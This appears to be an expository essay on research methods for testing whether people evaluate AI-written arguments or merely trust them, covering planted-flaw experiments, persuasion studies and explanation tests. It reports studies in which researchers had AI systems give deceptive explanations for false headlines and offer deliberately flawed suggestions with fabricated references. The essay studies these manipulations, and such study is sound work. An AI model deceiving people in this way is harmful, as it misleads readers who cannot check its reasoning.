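To find out how much a rating is worth, a researcher needs some other way to tell who evaluated the argument. The definition of evaluation suggests one. If a worse argument would have moved the person less, the researcher can write a worse argument and see whether it does. In a planted-flaw test, the researcher:

1. takes an argument that experts agree is sound and writes a second version with one decisive error;
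2. asks everyone how likely the conclusion is;
3. gives each person one of the two versions, chosen at random;
4. asks again, and compares how far the two groups moved.

The researcher still relies on people to say what they believe, but people can report what they believe much better than why they believe it.

Ruth's argument would be poor material for a test. It has no sound version, because the later trial found that the corticosteroid didn't reduce deaths. A researcher could instead choose a drug that does prolong life, describe a good randomised trial of it to one group, and describe a study with immortal time bias to the other. Then even the people who are persuaded by the flawed version would have a true belief about the drug.

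### Strong and weak arguments in persuasion research

The method comes from research on advertising and attitudes. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine advertisement that gave either strong or weak arguments for a product and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who had reason to care about the product, and the endorser mattered more to the others. Many later studies have compared strong and weak arguments in the same way, on the theory that only people who examine an argument will respond to its quality.

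This tests evaluation only if the weak arguments are really worse, but Petty and Cacioppo had chosen the arguments by how people reacted to them. They called an argument strong if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if they had mostly unfavourable ones. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) describes an objection by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who compared the main finding to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. If careful readers had not preferred the strong arguments, the researchers would have concluded that they had picked the wrong arguments.

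People can also dislike an argument whose logic is sound. Much of Petty and Cacioppo's material argued for a new final exam at universities. One strong argument was that the exam would lead to higher starting salaries, and one weak argument was that it would make students more anxious. A student who isn't persuaded by the second argument may just not want to be anxious. When Areni and Lutz (1988) asked people to judge the arguments, the strong and weak ones differed in how desirable the consequences seemed, but not in how likely the exam seemed to cause them. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) found that some "weak" arguments in published studies described such unwelcome consequences that they supported the opposite position.

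The 2002 paper assessed Petty and Cacioppo's 18 arguments using an independent checklist, with questions such as whether something else could explain a result. About 25% of the answers counted against the weak arguments, compared with 3% for the strong ones. Some of the weak arguments' faults were in their reasoning, and Areni and Lutz's participants had apparently not noticed those.

So the researchers wrote sound and flawed versions of new arguments, changing only the reasoning. The sound version said that grades had risen by 34% at a university that introduced an oral exam. The flawed version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, which could equally explain the rise. Students liked the exam no less after reading the flawed version. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts they listed mentioned a planted flaw.

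With 60 students, 30 for each version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. The list of thoughts is better evidence, although the researchers had asked for thoughts about the subject, not for faults in the argument. People seem to have suitable standards for judging arguments when asked. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues interviewed laypeople about why one argument was stronger than another, and the interviewees drew on general criteria from informal logic. Perhaps the students in the 2002 experiment could have found the flaws but weren't looking for them.

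### What a two-point difference would mean

Suppose a researcher runs the test with the drug argument and gets these invented results:

| | Sound version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in belief (percentage points) | 20 | 18 |
| Average rated understanding (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.8 |

If these averages are accurate, the argument was still 90% as persuasive without its only real evidence. A researcher who had collected only the ratings of understanding would have missed this and thought that both groups had done well.

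The two points that did depend on the flaw may have come from one reader in ten spotting the error and not moving at all while the rest moved 20 points, or from everyone being slightly less persuaded. Because the test compares groups, it can't show whether a particular reader evaluated the argument.

The difference might also be due to chance. The number of people needed in each group to detect a true difference of $\delta$ is roughly

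$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the changes in belief. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If $\sigma$ is 25 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 2,450 people per group, or 4,900 in all. With 100 per group, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, so the true difference could be anything from −5 to 9.

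The researcher only needs to know whether the flaw removed a large part of the persuasion, which takes fewer people to test than whether the difference is exactly zero. Detecting a drop from 20 points to 10 takes only 98 people per group. With 400 per group and the results above, the researcher could be fairly confident that the flaw reduced the argument's 20-point effect by no more than about 5.5 points.

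A small difference doesn't mean that people evaluated nothing. They may have checked nine steps and taken the tenth on trust, as Ruth might have done. To find out, the researcher can plant errors in different places and give another group only the AI's conclusion. Suppose this produces the following, again with invented numbers:

| What people read | Average rise in belief |
|---|---|
| The sound argument | 20 |
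| The argument with an error in step three | 9 |
| The argument with an error in step seven | 18 |
| The conclusion alone | 14 |

These people assessed step three but took step seven on trust. The conclusion alone moved them 14 points, which was most of the persuasion. The error in step three left them less persuaded than the conclusion alone did, presumably because spotting it made them doubt the AI.

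The two versions must also match in length, ease of reading and emotional tone, or readers may respond to those differences instead. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) explain in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people may learn that strong arguments tend to be long and then treat length as a sign of strength. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people were about 5.5% less accurate at detecting fallacies after an AI had rewritten the arguments to be more emotional, although they found the new versions only slightly more convincing.

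### Planted flaws in an AI's reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ran something close to a planted-flaw test on AI reasoning. Each of 800 people saw a picture with a short scenario and read an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some read reasoning without planted flaws, while others read a version in which the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and then how far they agreed with the verdict.

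| Version of the reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The contradictions and inventions clearly made people agree less, so people weren't ignoring the reasoning. The missing steps made little difference. Some of the people who reported an error when a step was missing were probably guessing, because 15.5% reported one even when there was none. After adjusting for guessing, only about 28% noticed the missing step. Ruth faced this kind of flaw too. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common fault in the reasoning that six AI models produced without any tampering.

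People who missed an error agreed with the verdict nearly as much (4.08) as people who read reasoning without errors, while those who reported an error agreed much less (3.30). We would expect this if noticing the flaw protects people from being persuaded by it, though those who already disagreed with the verdict may also have looked harder for errors.

The study probably overstates how closely people read AI reasoning in ordinary life, because the researchers asked everyone about errors before asking whether they agreed. They also didn't record people's opinions beforehand, so we know how much people agreed but not how much their opinions changed. Moral verdicts often have no agreed right answer, so someone could reject the reasoning and sensibly keep the conclusion.

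Experiments with a group that gets only the AI's conclusion are also useful, because they measure how much belief changes without an argument. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after hearing from an AI. When the AI called a false headline true without explaining why, belief rose by 0.71 points. A deceptive explanation added another 0.32, so the verdict alone accounted for over two thirds of the total increase.

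GPT-3's explanations were less persuasive about false headlines when they didn't logically support the verdict. This result is encouraging, but the study wasn't quite a planted-flaw test. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, some of which may have been easier to believe.

### Explaining the argument without the text

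A planted-flaw test needs many people. To learn about one person, a researcher can hide the argument and ask for an explanation:

1. The person rates how well they understand each step.
2. The researcher takes the text away.
3. The person explains, for each important step, why it makes the conclusion more likely.
4. The person rates each step again.
5. An expert who hasn't seen the ratings marks the explanations.

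The last stage matters most because a drop in the ratings may show only that a person has become more modest, and Ruth might not lower hers at all. An expert would see at once that she had only repeated what the chatbot told her. For full marks on step seven, she would have to say something like "this matters only if the two groups were similar and the researchers counted deaths the same way in both".

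STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, has adopted a version of this test for its 2027 meeting. Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI now makes it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee describes its new rules as experiments.

Such a test is hard to enforce. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes and a listed author must appear in it. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch, though they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. An author could rehearse a talk that an AI had planned, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a lemma is true. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they take up reviewers'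 time, and STOC expects far more papers than it used to get.

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) used an exam instead of a self-report. Each of 31 researchers took two supervised 15-minute exams, one on a paper of their own and one on an unfamiliar paper. An AI wrote the eight questions in each exam. The scores distinguished the two kinds of paper well, with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

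That is a much better result than most confidence ratings gave in studies of AI arguments, but the task was easier. Authors have usually spent months on their papers, so the exam had to distinguish them from people who barely knew the work. It would be harder to distinguish someone who had evaluated an AI's argument from someone who had read it attentively and believed it. In one type of question, people had to recognise which version of a claim matched the paper, such as which of four measures had a particular reliability score. A reader with a good memory could answer that without evaluating anything.

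Payan and colleagues say their exam measures whether someone *could* verify the work, which doesn't establish that they did. Asking someone to explain an argument has the same limit. Lehrer's superstitious lawyer would pass that test with full marks, although the cards changed his mind. Ruth might also be persuaded on Monday and, because her brother asks on Tuesday, only then work out why the argument was supposed to succeed.

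### New cases and failed steps

Applying an argument to a new case is harder to do from memory. A researcher could tell Ruth about a different study, in which people who attended at least ten sessions of a lung exercise course were less likely to die within a year than people who attended fewer, and ask whether this shows that the course saves lives. Ruth would probably say yes, whereas someone who could evaluate step seven would notice that patients had to live long enough to attend ten sessions.

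A researcher could give someone a puzzle with the same flaw as the chatbot's argument, but in a new setting. If she missed the flaw, that would be good evidence that she couldn't have found it in the chatbot's argument, though not decisive, because people often fail to recognise a familiar principle in a new setting. A right answer would show less, because she might spot the problem when a researcher presents it as a puzzle and still have believed the chatbot without looking for one.

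The researcher can also ask Ruth which step would have to fail for the conclusion to fail. In a similar type of question in Payan and colleagues' exam, test-takers give a realistic condition under which a paper's main finding would weaken and explain why. For each step of the argument, the researcher can ask Ruth how likely the conclusion would be if that step were wrong. She now thinks the conclusion is 80% likely, and without step seven she should return to about 40%. If she says 75%, either she hasn't seen how much the argument depends on that step or her belief rests on something else, such as trust in the chatbot.

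These answers are still predictions about herself, and people aren't very good at those. The researcher can check them by telling some participants that step seven is wrong and others that an unimportant detail in step six is wrong, then asking everyone for a new probability. If the first group drops from 80% to 50% and the second stays at 78%, the first group's belief does depend on the evidence in step seven. If both groups drop to 60%, they have probably just lost some faith in the chatbot.

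This shows what a belief depends on now, which may not be what produced it. Someone might have first believed the conclusion because of the chatbot's tone and come to rely on the evidence later.

### Written reasons

A simpler idea is to make people write down their reasons before they accept something. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tried this in a university data science course (*Think Before You Accept*, 2026). Students wrote a short research proposal and then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed: one cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed the wrong structure for a proposal. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to give a reason each time.

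| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons required | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Reasons required | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

The students who had to give reasons became better at telling sound suggestions from unsound ones. They accepted at least as many sound suggestions as the other students, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the improvement. Writing reasons also took extra time, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of that time from the effect of giving reasons.

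The students' reasons, however, were weak evidence that they had evaluated the suggestions. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". They also cited general rules, such as that extra evidence is always nice, or repeated the AI's rationale. For example, when the AI said a new structure would improve the flow, students gave that as their reason. Such a reason doesn't show whether the student assessed the suggestion, because anyone who had read it could have written the same thing.

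Students who correctly rejected the made-up theory most often said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. Of the 24 who said this, 18 gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned that something was factually wrong, including one who noticed that the journal's name sounded invented. Counting only the rejections would have meant crediting all these students with catching the flaw, though many of them would have accepted a fabricated theory that supported their hypothesis.

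Asking people for reasons changes what they do, so it can't show how they behave when no one asks. The students who wrote reasons accepted 24 percentage points fewer of the flawed suggestions, so their reasons are a poor guide to what the other students were thinking. A researcher who wants to know how people normally respond to a chatbot should ask for reasons only after people have given their new opinion, though some will then make up a justification, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments.

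Tao and colleagues also worry that the requirement mostly helps students who already know the subject. Asking Ruth for a reason might make her think harder about step seven, but it wouldn't teach her any epidemiology.

### Someone has to know where the flaw is

All these tests must be designed or marked by somebody who knows more than the person taking them. A researcher who plants a decisive error must know which step is decisive and that the original argument was sound, and whoever marks an explanation must know what a good one would contain. This is manageable when experts test laypeople. For example, epidemiologists could write both versions of the drug argument and test how many people like Ruth can tell them apart.

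Experts can also misjudge whether an argument is sound. The second COPD team that Suissa criticised thought it had avoided immortal time bias, and it might have offered its own study as the sound version. Both groups would then have read a flawed argument, and readers who sensibly rejected both versions would have looked insensitive to quality. Using an AI instead of experts doesn't remove the problem. In Payan and colleagues' study, an AI wrote and graded the exam, and some participants who disagreed with it began to doubt their own expertise.

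Mathematics has a better answer key in the proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A researcher could take a proof that has passed, change one step so that it no longer follows, confirm that the checker rejects it, and give mathematicians ordinary written versions of both proofs. This would work even for a proof that no human has fully understood. But the researcher would have to make sure the error was serious, because a checker also rejects proofs for trivial slips that any reader would forgive. Also, few arguments about medicine or policy can be put in a form that a program can check.

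When no person or program can check the argument, a researcher can still use a weaker test. They can ask an AI to argue for both answers to a question and give each argument to a different group. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that AI-written reasons shifted people's ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were, both when the reasons supported the answer and when they opposed it. If two opposite arguments shift people's views equally far, they can't be bringing people closer to the truth overall, and the researcher can see this without knowing which answer is right. The test doesn't show that anyone was unreasonable, since both arguments may have contained real evidence, and it can't find the flaw in an argument.

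Planting flaws for laypeople has another difficulty. If Ruth can't verify step seven, an error hidden there won't change her response, and we could have predicted that without an experiment. The researcher may therefore be tempted to plant something more visible, such as a claim in step seven that patients on the drug died at 1.71 times the rate of the others, so the drug cuts deaths by 29%. Ruth might well catch that. Catching it would show that she was paying attention and could do the arithmetic, but not that she could judge how the drug study's researchers had counted patients' time. Park and colleagues found that people were much better at noticing contradictions than missing steps, so someone could pass every test made of contradictions and still accept the chatbot's argument about the inhaler.

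The planted-flaw test is still useful for arguments readers can't check, but the researcher has to look at how far readers' opinions move as well as the difference between versions. A careful reader who can't check the step that differs will respond to both versions in the same way. If she recognises that she can't check it, she will change her opinion only as far as the source's reliability justifies. So a group that moves 5 points after either version may be behaving more sensibly than one that moves 20 points after the sound version and 18 after the flawed one.

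### Using self-reports with the tests

Self-reports can still help, mainly by showing where to look. A single rating for a ten-step argument hides the fact that the person may have treated the steps very differently. It would be better to ask about each step, immediately after reading, with a few possible answers:

- I checked this or already knew it.
- It seemed right, but I didn't check it.
- I took this on trust.
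- I didn't follow it.

A test has to present "I took this on trust" as a respectable answer, because it often is one. If people can only report that they understood a step well or badly, someone who trusted the source has no accurate answer.

For each important step, the researcher can ask whether the person checked it or took it on trust, then ask again after the person has tried to explain it. Someone who changes from "I checked this" to "I took this on trust" has learned something about their own reading, and the researcher should believe the second answer more than the first. If the answer stays the same, the researcher should examine the explanation itself.

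A planted-flaw test can then show whether these answers mean anything. Suppose the people in the drug experiment also report how they treated step seven:

| What they said about step seven | Rise after the sound version | Rise after the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked this or already knew it" | 18 | 6 |
| "I took this on trust" | 20 | 19 |

In these invented results, people who said they had checked the step were far less persuaded when it was wrong, but people who said they had trusted it were not, so the answers would be informative. If the first row had been 19 and 18 instead, "I checked this" would be no better evidence of evaluation than a high rating of understanding. A researcher could also use real results from this kind of test to begin replacing the made-up numbers in a likelihood ratio.

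The comparison has a weakness, because people answer the question after reading, and what they read may affect their answer. Someone who happens to spot the error may say "I checked this" because of that, while an equally careful reader of the sound version, with no error to find, might say only that it seemed right. The people in the first row would then differ in more than which version they read. Asking people beforehand how much they know about drug trials would avoid this, and Palod and colleagues found that such answers helped predict whose judgements were reliable.

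The questions may also make people read more carefully. Someone who has to account for ten steps will probably examine them more closely than someone chatting on a phone about an inhaler. The researcher can measure this effect by leaving the questions out for a random subset of participants and checking whether the flawed version persuades them more than it persuades the others.
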